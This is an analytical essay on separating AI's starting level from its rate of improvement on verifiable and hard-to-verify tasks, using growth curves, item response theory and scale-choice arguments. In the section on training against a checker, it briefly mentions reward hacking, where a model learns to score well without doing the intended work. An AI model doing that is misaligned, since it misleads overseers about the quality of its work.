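# Does AI start lower or improve more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks? Separating level from rate in evaluation data

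## Two explanations for the same gap

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are strongest at coding and mathematics, where a test or an answer key settles whether the work is right. They are weaker at work that somebody has to judge, such as a research plan or a philosophical argument. Researchers broadly agree that this gap exists, but they disagree about how it changes over time. Models could be improving just as fast on the work they do less well, or they could be improving more slowly on it, so that the gap widens. A single round of test results is consistent with either explanation, but the two lead to very different forecasts of when AI will do judgement-heavy work as well as people do.

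In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's coverage. Still, some newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These two verbal grades show improvement, but they aren't enough to calculate its rate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

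OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared the same week. By Newsroom America's account, OpenAI found that its models did worse on its employees' real tasks than on easier, verifiable ones. If the two sets of tasks differ in both difficulty and verifiability, we can't tell from the gap in scores which difference caused it.

### What makes a result hard to check

A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check easily and reliably, for example by running tests or comparing it with a known answer. A hard-to-verify task needs laborious, slow or disputed judgement. In the best-known treatment of this distinction, the July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. Reading through code for errors is tedious, but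 once an engineer has written thorough tests, a computer can check any new solution quickly.

Verifiability is also a matter of degree. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) used a different check for each of five domains in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*. They compared mathematical answers symbolically, matched the outputs on science questions, executed code, ran engineering designs through a solver, and judged clinical answers by their meaning. They class healthcare and large-scale engineering as hard to verify because evaluation is expensive in those domains. They add that even structured fields can be hard to verify at scale because automatic parsers and solvers can be fragile and slow.

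"Hard to verify" also covers several problems, which don't all have the same remedy. Some results can be checked, but only slowly. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei points out. *Benchmarking real work*, a May 2026 proposal for collecting test tasks from engineers' everyday jobs, assumes that grading one attempt takes about 5% of the time a person needs to do the task. At that rate, an expert needs two hours to grade one attempt at a 40-hour task, and grading twenty attempts takes as long as doing the task once. More money or a better automatic grader would solve most of this problem.

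Other results take a long time to arrive. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Forecasts are slow too, though checking them can cost almost nothing because the outcome is plain once the date arrives. Disputed results are worse, because neither money nor waiting reliably settles them. Two experts can study the same research agenda for as long as they like and still disagree about whether it is good. Sometimes the goal itself is unclear, before there is any result to check. *Benchmarking real work* counts these tasks as "fuzzy", along with tasks whose goal is clear but where nobody can easily tell whether an attempt reached it.

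An average over hard-to-verify tasks combines different kinds of tasks, which may well improve at different rates. If automatic graders get better every year, tasks that just take a lot of work to check could catch up with coding while tasks with disputed answers do not.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws the lines differently and reaches a gloomier conclusion. The starting point is how much of the uncertainty about the right output a model could resolve from its prompt. Majumdar calls that share the reliability ceiling, $R^*$, and splits what is missing into two parts:

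$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the part that more context would resolve, and $\delta_u$ is the part that depends on subjective factors with no fixed value. Both are zero for a fully verifiable task such as arithmetic. A medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable" because more tests could close the gap. Creative writing is unverifiable, and Majumdar argues that a ceiling remains there no matter how large models become. If so, progress in such domains would slow as models neared the ceiling, regardless of progress in coding.

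The ceiling limits how well a model can match a target output, but readers may enjoy a story that matches no target. Majumdar also shows that on most writing benchmarks the leading models' scores cluster well below the maximum, while on mathematics benchmarks with similar clustering the top scores are near perfect. But clustering at one date doesn't show that next year's models will score no higher.

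### Training against a checker

The usual explanation for the gap is a training method called reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and adjusts so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For language models, the reward was at first based on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, developers trained a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

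*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces the reward model with a checking function. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the function checks each one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that passes. Formally, training looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises the average of

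$$v(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $v(x, y)$ is the checker's verdict on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from the version that training started with, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Nothing in the expression requires a person to read the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checkers, and notes that they avoid the subjectivity and expense of collecting human preferences. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces training with such checkers to two 2024 projects, Tülu 3 and DeepSeekMath, and credits it with dramatic gains in mathematics and coding. It adds that rule-based rewards do not scale to complex tasks. Developers can use a reward model instead,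 but that risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

Wei turned this into a general expectation under the name "verifier's law". The ease of training AI to solve a task is, in Wei's words, "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

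- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

A task with these properties lets a model take a great many learning steps, each with a lot of signal. Wei therefore expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

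The mechanism is plausible, but the track record Wei cites is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and models have solved most of them so far. Wei also notes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. *Benchmarking real work* makes the same criticism of HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses to measure AI progress. Tasks that are hard to grade are rarely included in such collections, so the scores may overstate what models can do on long real-world projects. Because the record consists mostly of verifiable tasks, it can't show how quickly models improved on the rest.

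### Level, rate or jump

Verifier's law describes how easy it is to train models, but it doesn't predict how the gap should change over time. Studying that change requires separating a domain's level from its rate of improvement. The level is how capable models are in the domain at a stated date, and the rate is how much that capability rises per unit of calendar time, on a stated scale.

Under the level hypothesis, AI performs worse in hard-to-verify domains but improves at the same rate as in verifiable ones. This could happen if skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to other work with some loss, so that each new generation of models improves in both domains together. Newsroom America reports that *MIT Technology Review* treated the extent of this carry-over as the central question about METR's new results.

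Under the rate hypothesis, AI improves more slowly in hard-to-verify domains. Developers keep adding checkable training tasks and computing power, and each addition improves coding and mathematics more than it improves judgement.

The less familiar explanation, the jump hypothesis, is that coding and mathematics got a one-time boost when developers began to make heavy use of training with verifiable rewards, and that all domains have improved at the same rate since then. If so, the gap would look like a difference in level in data collected only after the jump, but like a difference in rate in data that include results from before and after it.

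Checkable tasks may not keep their advantage forever. A program that takes months to write may have a clear final test, but that test gives little guidance on the many decisions along the way, and large software projects often have vague goals. As models move on to longer tasks, the training signal in coding may come to resemble the signal in judgement-heavy work.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides some evidence on verifiable tasks. Epoch AI fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend roughly two to three times as fast. The simple form of the jump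 hypothesis therefore requires hard-to-verify domains to have sped up by about as much over the same period. Epoch AI could not test this because its three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up.

The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, even though a computer can score the results. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at such a constrained setting, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models. If the suggestion is right, a checkable result helps only where developers train on that kind of task.

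An invented example shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that models have a time horizon of 16 hours in a verifiable domain V and 1 hour in a hard-to-verify domain U. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Suppose also that the horizon in V doubles every six months.

| Years from now | V, doubling every 6 months | U, doubling every 6 months | U, doubling every 12 months |
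|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 256 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 1,024 hours | 64 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 | 4,096 hours | 256 hours | 16 hours |

If U doubles as fast as V, it reaches 16 hours in two years and stays two years behind. This delay is the calendar lag, the time one domain takes to reach the level that another has now. If U doubles only once a year, it takes four years to reach 16 hours. By then V is at 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work, and U needs another eight years to reach that level. So after four years, the same starting gap leads to AI that can handle six weeks of judgement-heavy work if U doubles as fast as V, or two days of it if U doubles once a year.

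The jump hypothesis fits today's figures too. Suppose that two years ago models managed tasks of just under four minutes in both domains, and that U has since doubled every six months to reach one hour. V doubled at the same rate but also had a single sixteen-fold jump, which put it at 16 hours. Someone who compares only V's first and last figures will see 256-fold growth in two years, or a doubling every three months, and will project 4,096 hours two years from now. If the jump never repeats, the correct projection is 256 hours.

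Real forecasts are sensitive to the same assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models two parts of research taste, the judgement used to choose experiments and interpret them. One part is knowing which small-scale gains will hold up at full scale, and experiments give steady feedback on that. The other is knowing whether a metric tracks anything of real value, which is much harder to supervise. In the model, the first skill improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second by only 0.5. With these rates, the model forecasts AI that dominates top human experts in February 2029. If both skills improve by 3, the date moves twenty months earlier, to June 2027.

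Some researchers think that judgement improves more slowly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google is far below what benchmark-based projections imply and is also growing more slowly. At an 80% chance of success, the projected time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The claim about growth is less well supported because it relies on OpenAI's figures from June to October, a short period for estimating a trend. It also compares those figures with projections rather than with measured progress on verifiable tasks.

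Other researchers suspect that judgement has been improving steadily and that the usual measurements hide it. If graders record only whether work is good enough to use, a model that gets halfway there scores zero, just like one that gets nowhere. One researcher instead split a research task into fourteen requirements and found progress years before any model passed the whole task.

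## The growth-curve model and what it can identify

Education researchers use growth-curve models to separate a low start from slow progress. The model estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person or group from repeated tests. *Statistical points and pitfalls* (Boscardin, Sebok-Syer and Pusic, 2022) illustrates the method with medical students who took a knowledge test at the start of their course, after 7 months and after 16 months. The average score rose from 142 to 159 to 176. Both gains were 17 points, but the second took nine months instead of seven, so learning had slowed a little. Men and women scored differently on the first test and the gap widened over the 16 months, so the two groups differed in both starting level and rate.

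For person $i$ at time $t$, the simplest version of the model is

$$y_{it} = (a + u_i) + (b + v_i)\,t + e_{it}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the average starting level and the average rate, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the amounts by which this person's level and rate differ from those averages, and $e_{it}$ is the difference between the observed value and the person's straight line on that occasion. Statisticians call $u_i$ a random intercept and $v_i$ a random slope. The model also estimates how the two are related, for example whether people who start lower gain more, as McCormick, Byrne and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hitchhiker's guide to longitudinal models*, a primer for brain researchers.

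Unlike a student, an AI model doesn't usually learn between tests, so the line has to run through successive models, and $t$ is a model's release date. Domains take the place of students, but two domains are too few to estimate a spread of levels and rates. McCormick and colleagues describe a similar problem with research sites and advise treating each site as a fixed category. Likewise, each domain $d$ can have its own fixed level $a_d$ and rate $b_d$. Random intercepts and slopes are still useful for the benchmarks within a domain, because there are more of them.

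### From ability to scores

Item response theory, which grew out of exam design, is a way to estimate latent ability, which can't be observed directly, from test scores. It places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, also describes a version that gives each question a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

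Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the version with discrimination, but for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. With one benchmark per domain, the expected score of a model with ability $\theta$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_d(\theta - D_d)}}$$

where $D_d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_d$ its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is S-shaped and almost flat at both ends. As Ho and colleagues point out, a benchmark therefore can't separate bad models from terrible ones, or good models from excellent ones.

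Now let ability grow in a straight line, $\theta = a_d + b_d t$. Taking the log-odds of the score (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) undoes the S-curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_d(a_d - D_d) + \alpha_d b_d\, t$$

*Longitudinal Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes in Clinical Trials* applies the same combination of growth curve and item response theory to repeated questionnaires about sleep.

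### Two numbers and four unknowns

On the log-odds scale, a domain's scores follow a straight line, defined by its height at time zero and its rise per year. These two numbers can't determine the model's four unknowns, which are initial ability, difficulty, discrimination and rate of improvement. The height depends on initial ability minus difficulty, so a low height could mean low ability or a hard benchmark. The rise is discrimination times rate, so a small rise could mean slow progress or low discrimination.

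Suppose that the verifiable domain V has a benchmark with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and that ability there starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year. In the hard-to-verify domain U, the log-odds start at −2 and rise by 0.5 a year, which means scores of 12% at first, 27% after two years and 50% after four. At least three explanations fit U's scores exactly:

| Explanation for U's scores | Starting ability | Rate per year | Benchmark difficulty | Discrimination |
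|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is weaker at U and improves more slowly | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AI is weaker at U but improves equally fast | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| AI is just as good at U and improves equally fast | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

More models and more years of data would measure the line more precisely, but they would never favour one row over another.

Ho and colleagues' model, which combines 38 benchmarks, has the same freedom. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does dividing every ability and difficulty by some number and multiplying every discrimination by that number. They fix the zero and unit by convention, giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. This is enough because they assume that each model has a single ability for all 38 benchmarks. If each model instead has a separate ability for each domain, each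 domain has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

The trade-off between discrimination and progress also affects estimates from real data. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used results for 66 models on 1,055 programming problems to test whether models from September 2024 onwards had gained more on hard problems than their results on easier ones would predict. When they estimated the extra gain and the hard problems' discrimination together, the estimated gain depended on the starting values of the calculation and sometimes changed sign. They therefore fixed the hard problems' discrimination in advance, relative to that of the easier problems. The extra gain was 1.35 log-odds units with relative discrimination set at 0.55, 0.74 at 0.83, and 0.40 at 1.00. The smallest gain would raise an 18% success rate to 25%, and the largest would raise it to 46%.

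Some quantities can be estimated without the missing information. If progress in a domain speeds up, the domain's discrimination cancels out of the ratio between the new rate and the old one. We can therefore ask whether judgement-heavy work sped up by the same factor as coding, as the simple jump hypothesis predicts, without putting the two on a common scale. This requires the same benchmark, or a properly linked set of benchmarks, to cover both periods.

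### What breaks the tie

Comparing levels and rates across domains requires an anchor, something measured in both domains that puts their scores on one scale. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) shows this algebraically for questionnaires. If one group of respondents may interpret every question differently from another group, changes to the questions' parameters can offset any shift or stretch in that group's abilities. Questions known to work the same way for both groups prevent this.

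People are the most natural anchor. Suppose that experts take the same benchmark as the models. If we subtract the experts' log-odds from a model's, the difficulty cancels out, and we learn whether the model is above or below the experts. Discrimination is still there, though, so the rates remain incomparable. Testing novices as well solves this. With $L$ for log-odds, the ratio

$$\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{novice}}}{L_{\text{expert}} - L_{\text{novice}}}$$

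contains neither difficulty nor discrimination, and progress comes out in novice-to-expert gaps per year.

The correction can reverse a conclusion about which domain improves faster. Suppose novices score 20% and experts 80% in V, while in U, where grading separates ability levels less well, they score 35% and 65%. The gap between novices and experts is then 2.77 log-odds units in V and 1.24 in U. If models gain 1 unit a year in V and 0.5 in U, they seem to improve half as fast in U, but they cover 0.40 of the human gap each year there and only 0.36 in V. This comparison assumes that the gap between novices and experts represents the same amount of ability in both domains. If experienced researchers have only slightly better judgement than beginners, the ratio overstates AI's progress in judgement.

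Human working time can also serve as an anchor. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, break the method into three steps: estimate how difficult each task is for AI, work out how that difficulty rises with the time people need, and convert each model's ability into a 50% time horizon. The method depends on human time predicting difficulty for AI. Human time predicts difficulty well on the 228 software tasks they reanalysed, but they note that METR found only a low correlation for tasks about understanding videos. A weak relationship also distorts the estimated rate of improvement. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) observes that if success hardly depends on task length, a tiny improvement moves the 50% time horizon a long way and implies an extremely short doubling time.

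Another approach is to grade the same attempts in two ways, for example by running tests on a program and asking an engineer to review it. The subject, task length and model's tools are then identical, so any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the grading. A strict reviewer makes the tasks harder, and an inconsistent reviewer lowers their discrimination. Grading human-written solutions both ways helps measure these effects.

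Exam designers usually link tests through shared questions. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, simulated reading tests modelled on a German study that follows pupils as they grow up. Each test had 25 questions, and neighbouring tests shared between three and nine of them. The shared questions are equally hard in both tests, so any difference in their estimated difficulty shows how far apart the two scales are. Linking the tests this way recovered the pupils' average progress without bias when all questions distinguished equally well between stronger and weaker pupils. When they did not, the estimates got worse, and Fischer and colleagues recommend sharing more than the customary 20% of questions.

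The AI equivalent would be tasks that span both domains, such as a data analysis with a checkable result and a written interpretation that someone has to judge. The analogy is imperfect because reading tests for older and younger pupils aim to measure one skill, whereas coding and judgement may be separate skills. A task that requires both measures a mixture, so it can link the two scales only if we know how much each skill contributes to success.

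Testing the same models in both domains is not enough to compare the domains' levels or rates of progress. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* links two versions of an exam taken by the same people by rescaling their abilities to have the same average and spread on each. This makes sense when both versions test the same knowledge, but with coding and judgement it would set the average gap to zero by construction. It would also largely equalise the rates, because the spread among models from different years comes mostly from progress. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has a related limitation, because its domain scores all rise at the same overall pace by design and so can't show which domain has improved faster over the long run.

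### The lag in years

Once both domains are on one scale, we can turn the gap into time. Let $\Delta a = a_V - a_U$ be the gap at time zero. The calendar lag $L$ at time $t$ satisfies

$$a_U + b_U(t + L) = a_V + b_V t$$

and therefore

$$L = \frac{\Delta a + (b_V - b_U)\,t}{b_U}$$

The lag is constant only if the two rates are equal, because only then does $t$ drop out. Take a gap of 2 units and a rate of 1 unit a year in V:

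| Years from time zero | Lag if U's rate is 1 | Lag if U's rate is 0.5 | Years since V was at U's level, if U's rate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The last column shows how long ago V was at U's level, using the same formula but with $b_V$ as the divisor. At time zero it gives two years whether U's rate is 1 or 0.5, so the observation that judgement today is where coding was two years ago supports both hypotheses equally. Forecasting from this that judgement will reach coding's present level in two years assumes that the rates are equal.

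The lag has the advantage of not depending on the unit of ability. Doubling every level and rate doesn't change it, and neither does any other relabelling of the common scale, even one that changes whether the rates look equal.

### When does AI "start"?

The "starting level" in a growth-curve model is ability at the date the analyst sets as zero. Moving that date forward by $c$ years changes the gap from $\Delta a$ to $\Delta a + (b_V - b_U)c$ but doesn't change either rate. Suppose that V improves by 1 unit a year and U by 0.5, and that the gap was 2 units in January 2025. Then it was zero in January 2021 and will be 3 units in January 2027. Analysts with the same fitted lines could therefore report either that AI started out equally good at both kinds of work or that it started far behind on U, depending on which date they set as zero.

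McCormick and colleagues show that all these versions of a linear model fit the data equally well, and that an analyst can calculate any of them from any other. They advise keeping time zero within the range of the data. In a study of people aged 6 to 18, a model that uses raw age estimates the starting level at birth, which is outside the ages tested. Within the range of the data, the choice of time zero depends on the question, as *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* notes, citing earlier work on growth curves. For AI, the useful question is how large the gap between the two domains is at a stated date, such as the latest month with good data in both.

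### A change of trend in 2024

The model so far assumes that each domain improves at a constant rate, but AI progress seems to have changed pace. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend of the best models in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their ability units a year. The date is uncertain, and so is the break itself, because when they ran the same procedure on simulated data without acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average. Still, Epoch AI's later analysis also found a faster trend among reasoning models.

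A break like this can look like a difference in level. Suppose V and U were equal until April 2024, when V sped up as above, and U sped up by the same amount a year later. The gap would grow by 0.337 units during that year, and from April 2025 the lines would be parallel, with U about six months behind. A study that began after April 2025 would find a stable difference in level, while a study limited to the year in between would find U improving at half V's rate. Both would be accurate for their period, but neither would show that U had followed the same path with a delay.

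Unequal periods create the opposite error. For example, V and U might both have sped up in April 2024, with V's scores covering two years on each side of the break and U's scores starting after it. A single straight line through V's scores would then give a rate of about 0.52, while a line through U's would give 0.689. U would seem to improve about a third faster only because its benchmark is newer.

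The usual solution is a piecewise model, which allows the line to bend or jump at a date $\tau$:

$$\theta = a_d + b_d t + j_d\,[t \ge \tau] + c_d \max(0,\, t - \tau)$$

The bracket equals 1 from date $\tau$ onwards and 0 before it. The term $j_d$ is a one-off jump and $c_d$ is the change in rate, so the rate after the break is $b_d + c_d$. Under the jump hypothesis, V has the larger $j_d$ and the rates after the break are equal.

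These estimates require models from both sides of the break in both domains. Meng and colleagues note that developers no longer offer access to the leading models from before the reasoning era, so a new benchmark can't recover the earlier trend for them. Even where old results survive, newer models have usually run with newer harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps, so the measured rate includes improvements in that software. If engineers have put more work into harnesses for coding than for research planning, part of the difference in rates may come from the harnesses.

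A faster rate since 2024 might also be temporary. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that much of the recent growth came from adding reasoning to base models, and that technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction. If so, a difference in rate between coding and judgement since 2024 could shrink as the gains from reasoning run out. The growth-curve model can't show how long a difference it finds in the data will last.

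### Plotting only the best models

Many trend lines include only frontier models, those with the highest measured score at their release. This makes sense for tracking what the best available AI can do, and Ho and colleagues estimated their overall rate of 0.55 units a year this way. But choosing models by their scores also favors models that scored high partly by chance.

Suppose five equally capable models take a benchmark whose measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 units. On average, the top scorer will appear 0.35 units better than it is. With twenty models the figure is 0.56, so if the number of models tested each year grows from five to twenty, the measured frontier rises by 0.21 units without any real progress. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the false rise is only 0.07. Noisy grading can therefore make a hard-to-verify domain seem to improve faster than it does, as long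 as the number of models is growing.

If an analyst picks the models that set records in coding and then plots their scores on judgement tasks, the gap between the two domains will look too wide, because the selection favours models that are unusually good at coding. The analyst can avoid this bias by using one list of models for both domains, chosen without reference to either set of scores, such as each developer's main release in each half-year.

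### How much data a rate needs

In an ordinary regression of ability on release date, let $n$ be the number of models, $s$ the typical distance of a model from the line, and $S_t$ the standard deviation of the release dates in years. The standard errors are then approximately

$$\text{SE(average level)} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{SE(rate)} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}\,S_t} = \frac{\text{SE(average level)}}{S_t}$$

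The average level is the level at the average release date. The rate is the slope of the line, which is hard to estimate precisely from models released close together. If releases are evenly spread over two years, the standard deviation of release dates, $S_t$, is 0.58 years, so the standard error of the yearly rate is 1.7 times that of the level.

The next table applies the rule to the gap between two domains, with $s = 0.4$ and independent errors in each:

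| Models per domain | Years covered | Standard error of the level gap | Standard error of the yearly rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With 16 models over two years, a level gap of 2 units is 14 standard errors from zero, so it is easy to detect. A rate gap of 0.5 units a year, large enough to double the wait in the lag example, is only about two standard errors from zero. Doubling the years covered reduces the standard error of the rate as much as quadrupling the number of models does. If new models keep arriving at the same pace, doubling the years also doubles the number of models, and the standard error falls by a factor of 2.8.

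Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, is a realistic guide to the precision we can expect. If the rates in two domains were estimated separately with this precision, the difference between them would need to exceed about 0.16 units a year, more than a quarter of the overall rate, to be distinguishable from chance. Testing the same models in both domains can lower this threshold, although it doesn't put the domains on one scale. A model that is ahead of the trend in coding is probably ahead in judgement too, and these shared deviations cancel out when we compare rates. If the deviations have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference halves.

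Other features of AI data, however, reduce the information it provides. Repeated runs of a model on the same task add less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Models from the same developer also resemble each other. Meng and colleagues' interval for the extra gain on hard problems excluded zero when they treated individual problems as the independent units, but it ran from −0.25 to 0.73 when they treated the eleven model families as the units.

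Education researchers commonly recommend at least three time points and about 100 people for a growth model, according to Boscardin and colleagues. In a comparison of domains, the number of benchmarks may limit precision more than the number of models or time points. Suppose that true rates of improvement vary between benchmarks within a domain with a standard deviation of 0.3 units a year. With four benchmarks in each domain, the standard error of the rate gap can't fall below 0.21, however many models are tested. Reducing it to 0.1 would take at least 18 benchmarks in each domain, and few hard-to-verify benchmarks have been in use long enough to show a trend.

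## Why the choice of scale can create or remove a rate difference

Even when an anchor puts two domains on one scale, the analyst still has to choose the units of progress, and that choice can decide which domain seems to improve faster. Suppose that a verifiable domain V and a hard-to-verify domain U have benchmarks with the same difficulty and discrimination. Models gain 1 log-odds unit a year in both domains, and U is always 2 units behind. Four yearly readings look like this:

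| Reading | Score in V | Score in U | Gap in points | V's gain in points | U's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38 | | |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 23 | 15 |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 38 | 15 | 23 |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 7 | 23 |

The gap widens from 38 points to 46, then narrows to 38 and 22, even though U and V improve at the same rate in log-odds throughout. Someone with only the first two readings would conclude that U was falling behind, and with only the last two, that it was catching up. This happens because the S-shaped curve is steepest near 50%, so V makes its fastest percentage-point gains earlier than U does.

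Other common units give still other answers for the same three years:

| Measure of progress | V | U | Which is faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 45 | 61 | U |
| Growth in success rate | 1.9-fold | 6.1-fold | U |
| Fall in failure rate | 10.5-fold | 3.3-fold | V |
| Log-odds gained | 3 | 3 | Neither |

### Differences that a new scale removes

In statistics, two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A claim that a year of progress raises ability more in V than in U is therefore a claim that time and domain interact. Psychologists met the same difficulty in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall drops further in the second condition, and a researcher concludes that forgetting is faster there.

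But the researcher measures the chance of a correct answer and wants to know the quality of the stored memory. Most theories of memory assume only that better memories produce more correct answers. Loftus drew four curves relating the two that satisfy this assumption. On two of them, memory quality also drops further in the second condition. On the third it drops equally in both, and on the fourth it drops further in the first.

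Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if a monotonic transformation (a change of scale that keeps all values in the same order) can eliminate it. The changing gap between V and U is removable, since switching from points to log-odds makes it constant. An interaction is nonremovable if the lines cross, because no such change of scale can alter which group is ahead.

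This problem can arise anywhere on a curved scale, though researchers often associate it with scores near 0% or 100%. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of a driver who has to travel 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

The analyst needs to know the exact curve, because knowing only that it is S-shaped doesn't help much. As Loftus points out, an S-curve bends one way in its lower part and the other way in its upper part, so it can distort a comparison in either direction. Log-odds are the right units of ability only if the curve is logistic, which is an assumption.

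### One training experiment in two units

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a recent training experiment, shows how much the choice of scale matters in practice. It trained small language models without human-written tasks or answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them. A separate model, the Judge, scores the answers and is trained further so that it keeps pace with the other two.

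Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with an earlier method, R-Zero, which rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts. This suits a mathematics problem but not a short story, and they report that R-Zero gained only "roughly half" as much on unverifiable tasks as on verifiable ones. The table gives the gains over the untrained model for R-Zero, J-Zero and a second earlier method, G-Zero, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The log-odds columns convert the average scores.

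| Method and model size | Verifiable, points | Unverifiable, points | Verifiable, log-odds | Unverifiable, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 4.73 | 3.08 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 4.32 | 2.31 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| G-Zero, 4 billion | 2.50 | 1.31 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| G-Zero, 8 billion | 2.40 | 2.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| J-Zero, 4 billion | 9.47 | 11.23 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| J-Zero, 8 billion | 7.88 | 10.18 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

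For both models, R-Zero improved less on unverifiable tasks than on verifiable ones when measured in percentage points, but more when measured in log-odds. In points, its gain on unverifiable tasks was 65% of its gain on verifiable tasks for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. The two scales disagree because the verifiable averages started at 45% and 51%, while the unverifiable averages started at 10% and 13%, where a one-point gain is more than twice as large in log-odds. Unverifiable tasks also show the larger gain if each benchmark is converted to log-odds before averaging. The smaller model gained 0.38 on unverifiable tasks and 0.23 on verifiable ones, and the larger model gained 0.25 and 0.22.

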